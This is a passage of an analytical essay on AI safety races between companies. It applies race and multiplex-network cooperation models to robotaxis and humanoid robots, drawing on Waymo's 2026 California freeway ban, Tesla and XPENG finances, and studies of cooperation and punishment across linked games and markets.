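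This evidence doesn't show that spending on robots has made cars less safe. Tesla had $43.5 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover a shortfall of that size every quarter for almost ten years. It may run short of engineers and computing power before it runs short of money. Outsiders can't check, because Tesla reports a single figure for research and development, $2.4 billion for the quarter, without separating cars from robots or safety from other work.

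Outside funding weakens this tie. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that Waymo raised $16 billion in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October. This money makes Waymo less dependent on Alphabet, whose shareholders were by then objecting to how much the parent company spends.

### Reputation, disasters and shared rivals

In a model with a shared reputation, a company whose unsafe work in driving is exposed would also earn less from robots in that round. Companies hope a good reputation carries over. Mobileye presents its safety record in driving as a reason to trust its humanoids, and Musk has compared what Optimus must do with how Tesla's software handles an unfamiliar city. A bad reputation could carry over too, but nobody can yet observe this at Tesla or XPENG because neither has outside humanoid customers who could leave.

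A firm-wide setback is more drastic, since a disaster in one domain would destroy the team's gains in all of them. It is more plausible when the company depends heavily on the damaged business. Cars brought in 73% of Tesla's revenue in the second quarter, so a driving disaster that stopped car sales would also threaten funding for Optimus. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo brings in 0.29% of Alphabet's revenue, and Alphabet could survive the division's complete failure.

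A disaster in one domain can bankrupt a company, which then loses both prizes. Shared software creates a separate risk, that the same fault will cause a disaster in each domain. A model should treat these cases differently, because closing one business quickly may save the other from bankruptcy but doesn't repair the software they both use.

Shared rivals are firms that have a link in both layers. Two firms working in the same domain have no link there if they serve different markets. Tesla and XPENG are the obvious pair, but so far they hardly compete. Tesla's robotaxis operate in the United States and XPENG's in Guangzhou. Tesla has approval for its supervised driving software in five European countries, and XPENG is testing there and hopes for a licence in the first half of 2027. Their humanoids may compete for outside customers from around the end of 2027, when Musk expects Tesla to begin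 deliveries. For now, Tesla's direct robotaxi rivals are Waymo and Zoox, which don't compete with it in humanoids.

### Waymo's freeway ban

California's order against Waymo followed a year of repeated failures. In December 2025 the company recalled about 3,000 vehicles after some passed stopped school buses. In May 2026 it paused freeway rides because its cars were driving into construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles for that fault, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Freeway rides resumed in July.

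The repairs didn't fully work. Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from all California freeways, calling its vehicles an "imminent hazard". Waymo said the Highway 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

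Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, although California's order didn't apply there. This resembles a firm-wide setback on a small scale, since a few cars in one region affected a service in several states. But Waymo kept operating on ordinary streets. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) points out that losing freeways could change its routes, journey times and prices compared with Uber and Lyft. No figures yet show how many customers it lost.

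Alphabet, Waymo's owner, seems to have suffered little from the ban. Its shares were up 0.8% on November 18, the day after the ban became public, according to finanzen.at's *Waymo zieht nach zwei Fahrfehlern die Notbremse auf US-Autobahnen* (2026). One day's share price is weak evidence, particularly since Waymo is such a small part of Alphabet, but nothing in the reports suggests that the ban affected DeepMind or Alphabet's other work. Because Waymo doesn't sell humanoids, the case can't show whether a company's customers would also lose trust in its robots.

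Rival robotaxi companies kept operating after the ban. On November 19, Tesla began offering public rides in Dallas in its Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel or pedals. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) notes that Tesla had announced the plan in October, so the ban didn't cause the expansion. Federal regulators had opened an investigation into the Cybercab one day after its Austin launch in September, before the ban.

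On December 3, a second California regulator, the Public Utilities Commission, voted to let robotaxi companies in all its permit programmes serve airports that agree. The regulators evidently didn't see Waymo's failures as a reason to restrict every company.

In the standard race model, a team caught being unsafe loses its earnings for that round but keeps its pace of development. A freeway ban also takes away driverless experience on the roads where the software most needs to improve, and may delay the company's progress towards the prize. In an early race, that delay could be a larger penalty than the lost earnings. The model may therefore underestimate what regulators can achieve by restricting operations.

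It is also unclear whether Waymo played UNSAFE at all. Careful teams can have failures, and an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, describes the company's expansion process as including closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads. The ban is evidence that these precautions were insufficient, but it doesn't show that Waymo knowingly skipped them to save time.

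### Are these early or late races?

In the standard example of an early race, the prize per round is 25 times ordinary earnings. Waymo's finances allow a rough comparison. Investors valued the company at $126 billion in February, and the Alphabet division that includes it had revenue of $372 million in the third quarter. If the valuation stands for the prize and each round lasts a quarter, the prize is worth about 339 rounds of revenue. Spread over a ten-year race, the prize per round is 8.5 times revenue. The ratio would be 25 for a race of 3.4 years, and below 1 only for a race longer than 85 years.

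By this measure robotaxis resemble an early race, though probably a less extreme one than the standard example. The calculation is crude because a valuation already allows for the chance of failure and includes the ordinary profits that investors expect later. The division also has other businesses, and after costs it lost $2.05 billion in the quarter. Several robotaxi companies might also share the market, which would shrink the prize for coming first.

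Software that assists a human driver looks more like a late race, because companies already earn steady income from it. Tesla had 1.48 million active users of its supervised driving software in June 2026, counting subscribers and people who had paid in full. In January, Mobileye estimated its future automotive revenue at $24.5 billion over eight years, or about $3 billion a year. Autonomous driving therefore includes at least two races with different incentives, and Tesla competes in both.

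Companies earn very little from humanoid robots compared with the prize they hope to win. Musk said on Tesla's second-quarter call, according to AllMind's transcript, that no humanoid could yet do generalised tasks. But Tesla is preparing to build a million robots a year in California, and XPENG expects IRON's sales and gross profits to exceed those of popular premium cars. These are ambitions, but current earnings are close to zero, so the ratio of the prize to those earnings is high even if success is many years away. In the model's terms, the humanoid race is therefore early, even though its products are far from finished.

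Some robot makers already have ordinary earnings. Yicai, which published 黄's article, also reported that Unitree's third-quarter net profit was about half that of the previous quarter. A model that treated all of robotics as one early race would leave out companies that already support themselves through sales.

### What can be measured

| Quantity in the model | Driving | Humanoid robots |
|---|---|---|
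| Ordinary earnings (b) | Partly, from company revenue and ride counts | Hardly, as few companies have outside sales |
| Prize (B) and length of race (W) | A rough prize from valuations, but no length | Only from company targets |
| Speed advantage (s) | No | No |
| Cost of precautions (c) | No, as accounts don't separate it | No |
| Exposure probability (p_fo) | Only the rate of public failures | No |
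| Setback probability (p_r) | Only a loose upper limit | No |
| Share of technology that carries over | No common measure of progress | No common measure of progress |
| Shared rivals | Yes, by counting companies in each market | Soon, once sales begin |

Driving has much better public data than robotics. California publishes ride counts, which show 1.53 million driverless Waymo rides in September 2026, the company's busiest month in the state (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Recalls and federal crash data are also public. Most of Tesla's early Optimus robots will work in its own training centre, where outsiders see much less.

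These data are still not enough to estimate the exposure probability. Waymo had a recall, a pause or a ban in at least three of the five quarters from October 2025 to December 2026, which suggests a rate of about 0.6 per quarter. But this rate counts visible failures, not shortcuts that came to light. The consequences were also milder than in the model. Waymo had a record September three months after its June recall, helped by an expansion of its service area in August. In a realistic model, exposure would remove only a fraction of earnings, and perhaps some progress.

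How much outsiders can see is partly a political choice. Before California's vote on robotaxi airport pickups, Tesla, Waymo, Zoox and Lyft all opposed new requirements to report data on airport trips, and the commission added none, according to Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026). The commission did require more companies to disclose where and when their cars can operate. Rivals in a race may thus cooperate to keep the exposure probability low.

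The setback probability is harder still to estimate, because disasters that ruin a company are rare. Tesla reported that by July 2026 its unsupervised cars had driven more than 380,000 miles without causing a notable incident (Teslarati, *Tesla Robotaxi will be a 24/7 service*, 2026). Even if that is correct, it only rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about one incident per 127,000 miles. The distance is far too short to estimate the rate of a disaster that might happen once in a hundred million miles.

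To measure the speed advantage of skipping precautions, an observer would have to know how fast the same company would have moved without them. Tesla held back a large robotaxi expansion until more of its next software version was ready, saying it needed greater confidence first. The delay shows that caution takes time, but not how much faster Tesla would have moved without it, so the speed advantage of 1.5 in the published simulations remains an assumption.

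## How does cooperation in one layer of a network affect the others?

Cooperation in one layer affects the others mainly through players' overall success. If a company does well in one domain, its rivals may copy what it does in another, even if its conduct there costs it money. Research on multiplex networks shows that this copying can sustain cooperation where it would otherwise disappear, but can also sustain defection where everyone would otherwise cooperate.

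This research is about cooperation in general. The players in its models don't compete for a final prize, gain speed by cutting corners, or risk a disaster. The results help explain how behavior spreads from one domain to another, but they can't show how high the risk must be before AI developers choose SAFE.

### The standard model

Two linked players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In most of these studies, two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The values of T and S define four games:

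| Game | T | S | Outcome in a large population without a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Above 1 | Below 0 | Everyone defects |
| Stag hunt | Below 1 | Below 0 | Everyone cooperates or everyone defects, depending on the start |
| Snowdrift | Above 1 | Above 0 | Cooperators and defectors coexist |
| Harmony | Below 1 | Above 0 | Everyone cooperates |

If SAFE counts as cooperation, the early AI race with a speed advantage of 1.5 is a prisoner's dilemma when the setback probability is 0.5 and a stag hunt when it is 0.7.

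*Evolution of Cooperation in Multiplex Networks* (Gómez-Gardeñes, Reinares and colleagues, 2012) set out the model that many later studies use. Each player has a node in every layer and a separate strategy for each layer. In every round, it plays against all its neighbours in all layers and adds up its payoffs. It then picks a layer at random and compares its total with that of one neighbour in that layer. If the neighbour's total is higher, the player may copy the neighbour's strategy for that layer only, and the chance of copying rises with the gap between the totals. A player never copies a neighbour with a lower total, but in later studies that use the Fermi rule it sometimes does.

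The model uses total payoffs because players know how well a neighbour does overall but see how it acts only in the layer they share. They therefore assume that the strategy they see explains the whole payoff. This is plausible for companies that publish one set of accounts for several products, though a well-informed rival can often tell which product makes the money.

### How cooperation in one layer can spread defection in another

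Suppose players A and B belong to a two-layer network in which both layers use a prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.5 and S = −0.5. In layer 1, A defects and its only neighbour is B, who cooperates and has three other neighbours, all cooperators. In layer 2, A and B both cooperate. A has four neighbours there and B has one, all cooperators.

| | Payoff in layer 1 | Payoff in layer 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
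| **Player A** | 1.5 (defects) | 4 (cooperates) | 5.5 |
| **Player B** | 2.5 (cooperates) | 1 (cooperates) | 3.5 |

In layer 1, B earns more by cooperating than A does by defecting, so B would have no reason to change if it looked only at that layer. But B compares its total of 3.5 with A's 5.5 and may copy A's defection.

In *Strategical incoherence regulates cooperation in social dilemmas on multiplex networks* (2015), Matamalas, Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues use a version of the copying rule in which the probability of copying is the gap between the two players' total payoffs, divided by the product of the range of possible payoffs and the number of links of the player who has more. Here the gap is 2, both players have five links, and payoffs range from −0.5 to 1.5, so B copies A with probability 2 / (5 × 2), or 20%.

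If B switches to defection, A no longer gains anything from B, and A's total falls to 4. B's total rises to 5.5 because it now exploits its three other neighbours in layer 1. Those neighbours each lose as a result and may copy B. A's earnings from cooperation in layer 2 have therefore caused defection to spread in layer 1.

### Players who cooperate in some layers and defect in others

Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues simulated 250 players on up to 20 layers. Each layer was an independent random network in which players had 3 neighbours on average, or 20 in a second series. The game was a mild prisoner's dilemma in which S was 0, so a cooperator lost nothing by meeting a defector. Adding layers reduced the average level of cooperation when T was low but increased it when T was high, and some cooperation survived even at values of T above 3.

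This resilience depended on players being able to act differently in different layers. When each player had to use one strategy everywhere, cooperation collapsed as T rose, and it collapsed faster with more layers. A player with a single strategy is in effect playing on the merged network. With 20 layers and 3 neighbours in each, such a player has about 60 neighbours, too many for cooperators to form protected groups.

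A company-wide policy corresponds to this second case, so the result is a reason not to assume that behaving the same way in every domain helps cooperation. This reason is weaker for AI developers than for the simulated players, because a company with two rivals in each of two domains has at most four rivals in the merged network.

Cooperation also requires some structure within the layers. If every player is a neighbour of every other in each layer, everyone ends up defecting in all of them.

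Matamalas and colleagues extended the model to all four games, with 1,000 players and 3,000 links in each randomly drawn layer. Moving from one layer to ten raised average cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt but lowered it from 73% to 66% in the snowdrift game. In the harmony game, where everyone cooperates on a single layer, average cooperation fell to 93% with five layers and 91% with ten.

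Most of the cooperation came from players who cooperated in some layers and defected in others. In the prisoner's dilemma, many players defected in every layer, but hardly any cooperated in every layer. Cooperators earn 1 from each other, so cooperating elsewhere can make up for defection in one layer, but once most players defect, defecting elsewhere can't make up for cooperation in the same way because defectors earn nothing from each other.

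Earnings from other layers can help defection spread even in the harmony game, where a player always earns more by cooperating. Suppose T and S are both 0.5 and there are five layers. One player defects in layer 1, where it has three neighbours, and everyone else cooperates everywhere. A neighbour with three links in each layer earns 2.5 in layer 1 and 12 in the others, for a total of 14.5. If the defector also has three links in each layer, it earns 13.5 and may go back to cooperating. But if it has two extra links in the other four layers, it earns 15.5, and its neighbours may copy its defection even though defecting lowers its total.

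Matamalas and colleagues calculated that such a defector is more likely to survive when there are more layers, because layer 1 makes up less of its total payoff. It is less likely to survive when players have many neighbours, because one of them will probably have a higher payoff.

Extra layers can also delay these long-run results. In one of the slowest cases, cooperation on a single layer settled after 10,000 to 20,000 rounds of play and copying, but with several layers it took at least ten times as long.

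### Sharing the same neighbours

Link overlap is the number of links that appear in both layers, divided by the number that appear in at least one. If two layers have 100 links each, and 50 links in each layer join the same pairs of players, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. High overlap means that many pairs of AI developers are rivals in both domains, which is not yet true of autonomous driving and humanoid robots.

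In *Determinants of public cooperation in multiplex networks*, Battiston, Perc and Latora (2017) used a public goods game to test the effect of overlap. In each group of five players, cooperators put one token each into a common pool and defectors put in nothing. The game multiplies the pool by a factor r and divides it equally among all five. At r = 3.75, for example, a contributor gets back only 0.75 of each token, a loss of 0.25, while the other four members gain 0.75 each.

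The simulations had 10,000 players, each with four neighbours in every layer. On a single layer, cooperators survived only if r was at least 3.75. With two identical layers the threshold fell to 3.25, and with ten it fell to 2.35. When the layers had no links in common, the threshold stayed at 3.75 however many layers there were.

Overlap between layers helps cooperation because cooperators can form groups in the same place in both. A player inside such a group has the same cooperative neighbours in both layers, and its earnings in each layer help its strategy survive in the other. Without overlap, a player's neighbours in one layer are unrelated to its neighbours in the other, so the groups can't support each other.

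With two layers, the benefit of overlap shrank quickly once the overlap fell below 0.25, the level at which each layer shares 40% of its links with the other. Overlap made no difference to how high r had to be before everyone cooperated. It matters mainly when cooperation is close to dying out.

### Sharing the same hubs

Degree correlation between two layers is high when the players with many neighbours in one layer (the hubs) also have many in the other, even if those neighbours are different players.

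Kleineberg and Helbing (2018), in *Topological enslavement in evolutionary games on correlated multiplex networks*, simulated 4,000 players on up to 16 scale-free layers, using the Fermi rule. They divided each player's total payoff by the number of layers but not by the number of links, so hubs kept the earnings advantage they have on a single scale-free network.

One of their examples uses the harmony game with T and S at 0.5. Suppose a hub has 50 neighbours in each of two layers, and half of them cooperate in each layer. The hub cooperates in layer 1 and earns 37.5, and it defects in layer 2 and earns 12.5. If its neighbours have no other links, none of them earns more than 1.5 in total. They copy the hub in both layers, so defection takes over in layer 2, even though it would have died out there if the layer were isolated.

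Hubs can spread cooperation in the same way. In a second example, a prisoner's dilemma with three layers, a hub cooperates in layer 1 and loses 0.5 there, while one of its neighbours defects and earns 1.5. But the hub earns 5.5 across all three layers and the neighbour earns 0.5, so the neighbour is likely to start cooperating. If the player is a hub only in layer 1, its total is −1 and the neighbour's is 1, so the hub tends to copy the neighbour's defection.

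When the network had many layers and strong degree correlation, the game's payoffs had almost no effect on cooperation. Average cooperation was about 50% in both the harmony game and the prisoner's dilemma, because half the players had started as cooperators. In each run, some layers reached nearly full cooperation and the others nearly full defection. When only 30% of players started as cooperators, about 30% of the layers became cooperative. Kleineberg and Helbing call this topological enslavement, meaning that the hubs' positions and initial choices determine the result. Under these conditions, a reward for cooperation that worked well in one isolated layer could have no effect.

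The two-layer results are the most relevant to a company active in just two domains, and they were similar to those on a single network, whether or not the layers had the same hubs. Without degree correlation, even 16 layers changed the outcomes only mildly. The stronger claim therefore applies to firms that dominate many domains, and it assumes that rivals judge them by total earnings.

### When layers settle into opposite states

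Layers can end up with opposite behavior because cooperation is more rewarding in one of them. In the model of Battiston, Perc and Latora, everyone cooperated in one layer and everyone defected in the other when the factor r was above 6 in the first and below 3.75 in the second, with or without overlap between the layers. When the difference was smaller and the layers had identical structure, cooperators survived if the average of the two factors was above 3.25, so a layer with r = 3.7 could make up for one with r = 2.9.

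Layers can also diverge even when their games and networks are the same. Physicists call this symmetry breaking. A small random difference grows until one layer has many more cooperators than the other. In their 2026 review, Battiston and colleagues describe two-layer models in which a player's score combines its payoffs from both layers. Giving the other layer more weight raises overall cooperation, but above a certain weight, one layer gains more than the other. In a version where only some players count their payoffs from the other layer, cooperation is highest when an intermediate share of players do.

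Takesue (2020), in *Symmetry breaking in the prisoner's dilemma on two-layer dynamic multiplex networks*, let cooperators replace a defecting neighbour with a random player. The simulations started with 1,000 players who had the same neighbours in both layers, about ten on average. On a single network, this kind of replacement usually helps cooperation a great deal. With two layers and a moderate rate of replacement, it helped cooperation in only one layer, while cooperation in the other stayed low or fell. In most cases overall cooperation didn't rise much above 50%, even at the replacement rate that helped most.

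Takesue compared players by their average payoff per game across both layers. A player with many cooperative neighbours in one layer plays most of its games there, so it can defect in the other layer and lose its partners with little effect on its average. In an earlier model where players compared total payoffs, fast changes of neighbours led to full cooperation in both layers. Takesue suggests that the scoring explains the different results, since a player judged by its total payoff gains from having many cooperative partners in each layer.

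When players copy strategies across layers, the layers' levels of cooperation become more similar. *Biased imitation in coupled evolutionary games in interdependent networks* (2014) couples a prisoner's dilemma in one layer with a snowdrift game in the other. A player revising its strategy sometimes looks at a neighbour in the other layer. According to Battiston and colleagues' review, even a small amount of such copying increases cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and reduces it in the snowdrift game. In a similar model, the gain was larger than the loss. Among companies, this would resemble a robotics team adopting a carmaker's testing practices. Such copying could bring careful habits into a careless industry, but also the reverse.

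### When one layer changes the stakes in another

In *Evolution of cooperation and competition in multilayer networks* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), players compare only their payoffs in a single layer. The layers still affect each other, because how players act in one layer changes the payoffs available in the other.

One layer is a public goods game. In the other, groups of five players compete for a fixed resource M and divide it in proportion to effort. Low effort costs 1 and counts as cooperation, while high effort costs 6 and counts as defection. When M is 18, five low-effort players earn 2.6 each. A player who alone switches to high effort earns 4.8, but if all five switch, they each lose 2.4.

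The resource M in the competition grows as more players cooperate in the public goods game, while the factor r in the public goods game falls as more players choose high effort in the competition. At the feedback strength used in most of the simulations, the level of cooperation could raise or lower M and r by up to 40%, so an r of 3.7 could vary between about 2.2 and 5.2.

When M was small, players mostly cooperated in both layers, and cooperation in each layer supported cooperation in the other. As M grew, high effort spread in the competition and undermined cooperation in the public goods game. When that cooperation collapsed, the resource shrank, and the competing players sometimes all returned to low effort. At still higher values of M, everyone defected in both layers. A higher r, which made cooperation more productive, increased cooperation in the public goods game, but the extra resources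 made the competition fiercer.

Stronger feedback could help or harm. When M was 25, moderate, equally strong feedback in both directions produced full cooperation in both layers and the highest average payoff. When M was 15, some of the best results came from strong feedback in one direction and weak feedback in the other.

This model represents companies that share technology or money between domains better than the models based on total earnings do. If joint work on one product makes a second market more valuable, firms may have a stronger reason to compete for that market. But the competition has no finish line, and high effort wastes resources without endangering anyone, so the model represents only part of an AI race.

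### When each layer can be treated alone

Adding payoffs across layers doesn't always make cooperation in one layer depend on the others. Chen, Chen and Fu (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks*, derived a case in which the condition for cooperation in each layer depends only on that layer. Players have two traits, one for each layer, and interact in a layer only with players who share the relevant trait. Anyone can copy anyone else, and whose strategies spread depends on total payoffs.

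Let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection. If payoffs have only a weak influence on copying, selection favours cooperation in a layer when

σR + S > T + σP.

The number σ depends on the traits available in that layer and on how often players change traits and strategies at random. It grows with the number of traits, because players then meet in smaller groups and cooperators meet each other more often. With R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, σ must exceed 2.5, whatever game the players play in the other layer.

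Each layer can be analyzed separately because the effects of small payoffs add up. Random changes make cooperators and defectors in layer 1 equally likely to have any given strategy in layer 2, so on average, payoffs in layer 2 give neither group an advantage in layer 1. Dependence between the traits can change σ, but each layer still has its own condition.

The layers don't stay separate when payoffs matter more. Chen and colleagues simulated two layers with the same prisoner's dilemma and found less cooperation than on a single layer with the same intensity of selection. Doubling the intensity on the single layer reduced cooperation below the two-layer level, so adding a second layer isn't equivalent to doubling the payoffs. When one layer had a prisoner's dilemma and the other a snowdrift game, each had less cooperation than it would have had alone.

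*Evolution of prosocial behavior in multilayer populations* (2020) reaches the much more favourable conclusion that joining layers often promotes cooperation in all of them, even if each layer alone would favour defection or spite (harming others at one's own expense). It derives mathematical results for any set of layers and any starting arrangement of strategies, and applies them to small and large two-layer networks and six real social networks.

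How strategies are first assigned probably explains part of the disagreement. If the players who start as cooperators in one layer also start as cooperators in the other, their earnings in each layer can help cooperation spread in both. Chen and colleagues remove this advantage by drawing each player's strategies in the two layers independently.

### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in several ways at once:

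| Study | Game and number of layers | Neighbours in different layers | What players compare | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma, up to 20 | Unrelated | Totals | Higher when T is high, lower when T is low |
| Matamalas and colleagues | Four games, up to 10 | Unrelated | Totals | Higher in two games, lower in two |
| Battiston, Perc and Latora | Public goods game, up to 10 | From identical to entirely different | Totals | Higher only with overlap |
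| Kleineberg and Helbing | Four games and public goods game, up to 16 | Same hubs or unrelated | Average per layer | Depends on the start if there are many layers with the same hubs |
| Takesue | Prisoner's dilemma, 2 | Identical at first, then changing | Average per game | Often higher in one layer only |
| Zhu and colleagues | Competition and public goods game, 2 | Identical | Payoffs in one layer | Higher or lower, depending on the stakes |
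| Chen and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma and snowdrift, 2 | Players with the same trait | Totals | Unchanged under weak selection, lower under stronger selection |

The severity of the dilemma explains much of the conflict between studies. When layers are unrelated and payoffs are summed across them, adding layers lets some cooperators survive in conditions where a single layer would have only defectors, and some defectors survive where it would have only cooperators. Multiplex networks will therefore appear to help cooperation in studies that look mainly at harsh dilemmas, and to hurt it in studies that look at mild ones.

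The conflict over overlap is harder to explain. Battiston, Perc and Latora found no benefit without overlap, but Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues found a large benefit on random layers. Two such layers, with 250 players who have three neighbours on average, share only about 1% of their links by chance. The studies used different games and copying rules. In the 2017 study every player also had exactly four neighbours per layer, while in the 2012 study some players had more neighbours than others and could earn more. Since neither study varied these features one at a time, it isn't clear how much overlap matters in a prisoner's dilemma.

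Overlap and degree correlation are also easy to confuse, because identical layers share both links and hubs. Battiston, Perc and Latora could isolate the effect of overlap because their networks had no hubs. Kleineberg and Helbing varied the two separately on scale-free networks and found that overlap hardly mattered once the same players were hubs in many layers. Overlap therefore seems important when players are of similar size, while degree correlation seems important when a few players are much larger than the rest and compete in many domains.

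For companies, the most important factor may be which results players compare. Earnings in one layer can sustain a strategy in another only if players judge each other by their combined results. If companies instead compared products within one domain, a profitable car business would no longer make careless work on robots look successful. That would remove both the harm in the two-player example and the protection that success elsewhere can give to careful firms. The domains would then affect each other only through direct ties such as technology, money or reputation.

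Companies may also copy firms they don't compete with. *Degree mixing in multilayer networks impedes the evolution of cooperation* (2014) uses one layer for playing and another for choosing whom to copy. Cooperation suffers when well-connected players tend to link to each other in both layers. Earlier studies had found that cooperation does best when players copy the same partners they play against. In *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks through asymmetry between interaction and replacement*, Inaba and Akiyama (2023) found some exceptions where cooperation did better when players copied from a wider or narrower circle than the one they played in.

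All these results come from mathematics or simulation, and Kleineberg and Helbing call for experiments with people. In the models, a player can copy a successful neighbour but can't respond to defection in one layer by defecting in another, as real companies can. Basak and Sengupta (2024) study this kind of response in *Evolution of cooperation in multichannel games on multiplex networks* by linking a player's strategies across layers.

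## Can conduct in one domain be punished in another?

In theory, conduct in one domain can be punished in another. If two companies compete in both driving and robotics, each can respond to the other's careless work on cars by withdrawing cooperation on robots. This wider threat can sustain cooperation in a domain where it would otherwise fail. But laboratory experiments have produced mixed results on whether it raises cooperation, and in an AI race the retaliation may come too late or be too small.

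The basic theory comes from economics. In *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, Bernheim and Whinston (1990) studied firms that compete repeatedly in several markets. A firm that cheats in one market risks retaliation in all of them. Here, cooperating means keeping prices high and cheating means undercutting a rival, but the same reasoning applies to any conduct that rivals can observe and respond to, including safety work.

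### Adding up the temptations

A firm tempted to cheat compares what it gains now with what it loses later, when its rival stops cooperating. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of receiving 1 in the next period. If δ is 0.5, losing 1 in every later period is equivalent to losing 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1 today. In general, the sum is δ/(1 − δ).

Here is an illustrative case with δ = 0.5:

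| | Gain from cheating | Loss per later period | Value of the loss today | Does cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Domain 1 alone** | 1 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| **Domain 2 alone** | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | No |
| **Both, linked** | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | Yes |

If the rival retaliates only in the domain where the firm cheated, the firm will cheat in domain 2. If the rival retaliates in both, a firm that cheats at all might as well cheat in both. Cheating in both gains it 3 and loses it 3.5, so it does better to cooperate in both. Linking the domains works because the threatened loss in domain 1 is more than enough to deter cheating there, and the excess helps deter cheating in domain 2.

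Linking can also reduce cooperation. In this example, cooperation needs a δ of at least 0.33 in domain 1 alone, 0.57 in domain 2 alone and 0.46 in the linked pair. If δ is 0.4, a firm that expects retaliation in both domains will cheat in both, because it gains 3 from cheating and loses only 2.33 from the retaliation. Without the link, it would still cooperate in domain 1. Montez, Laferrière and colleagues (2021) note in *Multigame contact and cooperation* that a casual reader of the theory could miss this.

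For each firm separately, the total loss from punishment must also outweigh the total gain from cheating. Suppose firm A faces the weak incentives of domain 2 in driving and the strong ones of domain 1 in robotics, while firm B faces the reverse. Linking the domains then restrains both firms. But if A faces the weak incentives in both domains, it gains 4 by cheating and loses 3, and B's surplus does not offset the difference. Linking is therefore unlikely to restrain a firm that is behind in every race.

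Eizenberg, Shilian and Blanga (2021) found this condition important in real markets. In *Estimating the Potential Effect of Multi-Market Contact on the Intensity of Competition*, they estimated the gains and losses of the two firms that lead both the packaged hummus and instant coffee markets in Israel. Linking the markets could have raised prices only slightly, perhaps because the firms did not each have the stronger brand in a different market.

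### When linking adds nothing

If the two domains are identical, combining them doesn't change whether cooperation holds. Two copies of domain 1 give a gain of 2 and a loss of 4, so cooperation still holds, while two copies of domain 2 give a gain of 4 and a loss of 3, so it still fails. Bernheim and Whinston call this the irrelevance result. It applies when identical firms with constant unit costs meet in identical markets and know what their rivals have done.

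Relaxing any of these conditions can make linking useful. *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information* (Thomas, 1998) gives an example with two markets that differ only in how heavily firms discount the next period, as they would if they met half as often in the second. Cooperation requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.5 in the first market alone and 0.707 in the second alone, but linking the markets sustains cooperation in both once δ reaches 0.618.

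The irrelevance result also assumes that a firm values every extra dollar of profit equally. Spagnolo (1999) argues in *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion* that managers' incentives, taxes and imperfect financial markets tend to make each extra dollar worth less to the firm than the last. Losing profits in two markets at once then hurts the firm more than the sum of the two separate losses, so linking punishment across markets can help sustain collusion even if the markets are identical.

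Imperfect information has a more complicated effect. When a robotaxi drives into a construction zone, a rival can't easily tell whether the company skipped tests or was unlucky. Thomas considers two markets, each with a one-in-four chance that bad luck looks like cheating, where firms respond to apparent cheating by ending cooperation for good. Without linking, cooperation survives the first period in both markets 56% of the time, in one market 38%, and in neither 6%. If a bad result in either market ends cooperation in both, cooperation survives in both 56% of the time and in neither 44%.

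Firms can do better by responding leniently to a bad result in one market and retaliating harshly only when both markets have bad results. This works only if bad luck is common enough. When bad luck is rare, a firm can cheat in one market and count on a good result in the other to escape the harsher response. For AI developers, such a rule would mean responding leniently to a failure in driving alone but harshly if the same company's robots also failed.

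### Strategies that evolve when players can link games

The economic theory shows which kinds of cooperation are possible, but not whether firms will find them. *Evolving cooperation in multichannel games* (Donahue, Hauser and colleagues, 2020) uses an evolutionary model to study the second question. In a multichannel game, the same two players play several repeated games side by side. Here there are two games. In each, a cooperator gives up 1 unit of payoff so that the other player gains 5 in game 1 or 3 in game 2.

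A player's strategy is a list of probabilities of cooperating in each game, given what the other player did in the previous round. In unlinked play, the response in each game depends only on the other player's action in that game, so the list has four entries. In linked play, each response depends on the other player's actions in both games, so the list has eight. A linked player can respond to a defection in game 2 by defecting in game 2, in game 1, or in both.

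The population has 50 players, all of whom start by always defecting. New strategies appear at random, and players copy successful ones under the Fermi rule. Averaged over 1,000 simulations, cooperation evolved as follows:

| | Game 1 (benefit 5) | Game 2 (benefit 3) |
|---|---|---|
| **Unlinked** | 74.1% | 37.5% |
| **Linked** | 87.2% | 64.4% |

Players in unlinked games mostly learned to reciprocate while sometimes overlooking a defection. When the games were linked, players became less cooperative in both after a defection in either. Donahue and colleagues call this strategy Linked Tit-for-Tat.

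Linking helps because it gives players more ways to make defection unprofitable. Defecting in game 2 raises a player's payoff by 1, so the other player's response must reduce the defector's benefits by at least 1. If the other player can respond only in game 2, it must defect there at least a third of the time. If it can respond in either game, five times its chance of defecting in game 1 plus three times its chance of defecting in game 2 must be at least 1. For example, it could always cooperate in game 2 and defect in game 1 one time in five.

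Strategies that cooperate fully with each other and make cheating unprofitable are therefore more common among linked strategies. They are also harder to displace. It took more than 18,000 randomly generated newcomers before one replaced such a strategy in linked games, compared with about 1,000 in unlinked games.

The number of such strategies grows even when the two games are identical. This doesn't contradict Bernheim and Whinston, because linking identical games makes no new outcome possible and only makes it easier for a population to find, by trial and error, an outcome that was already possible.

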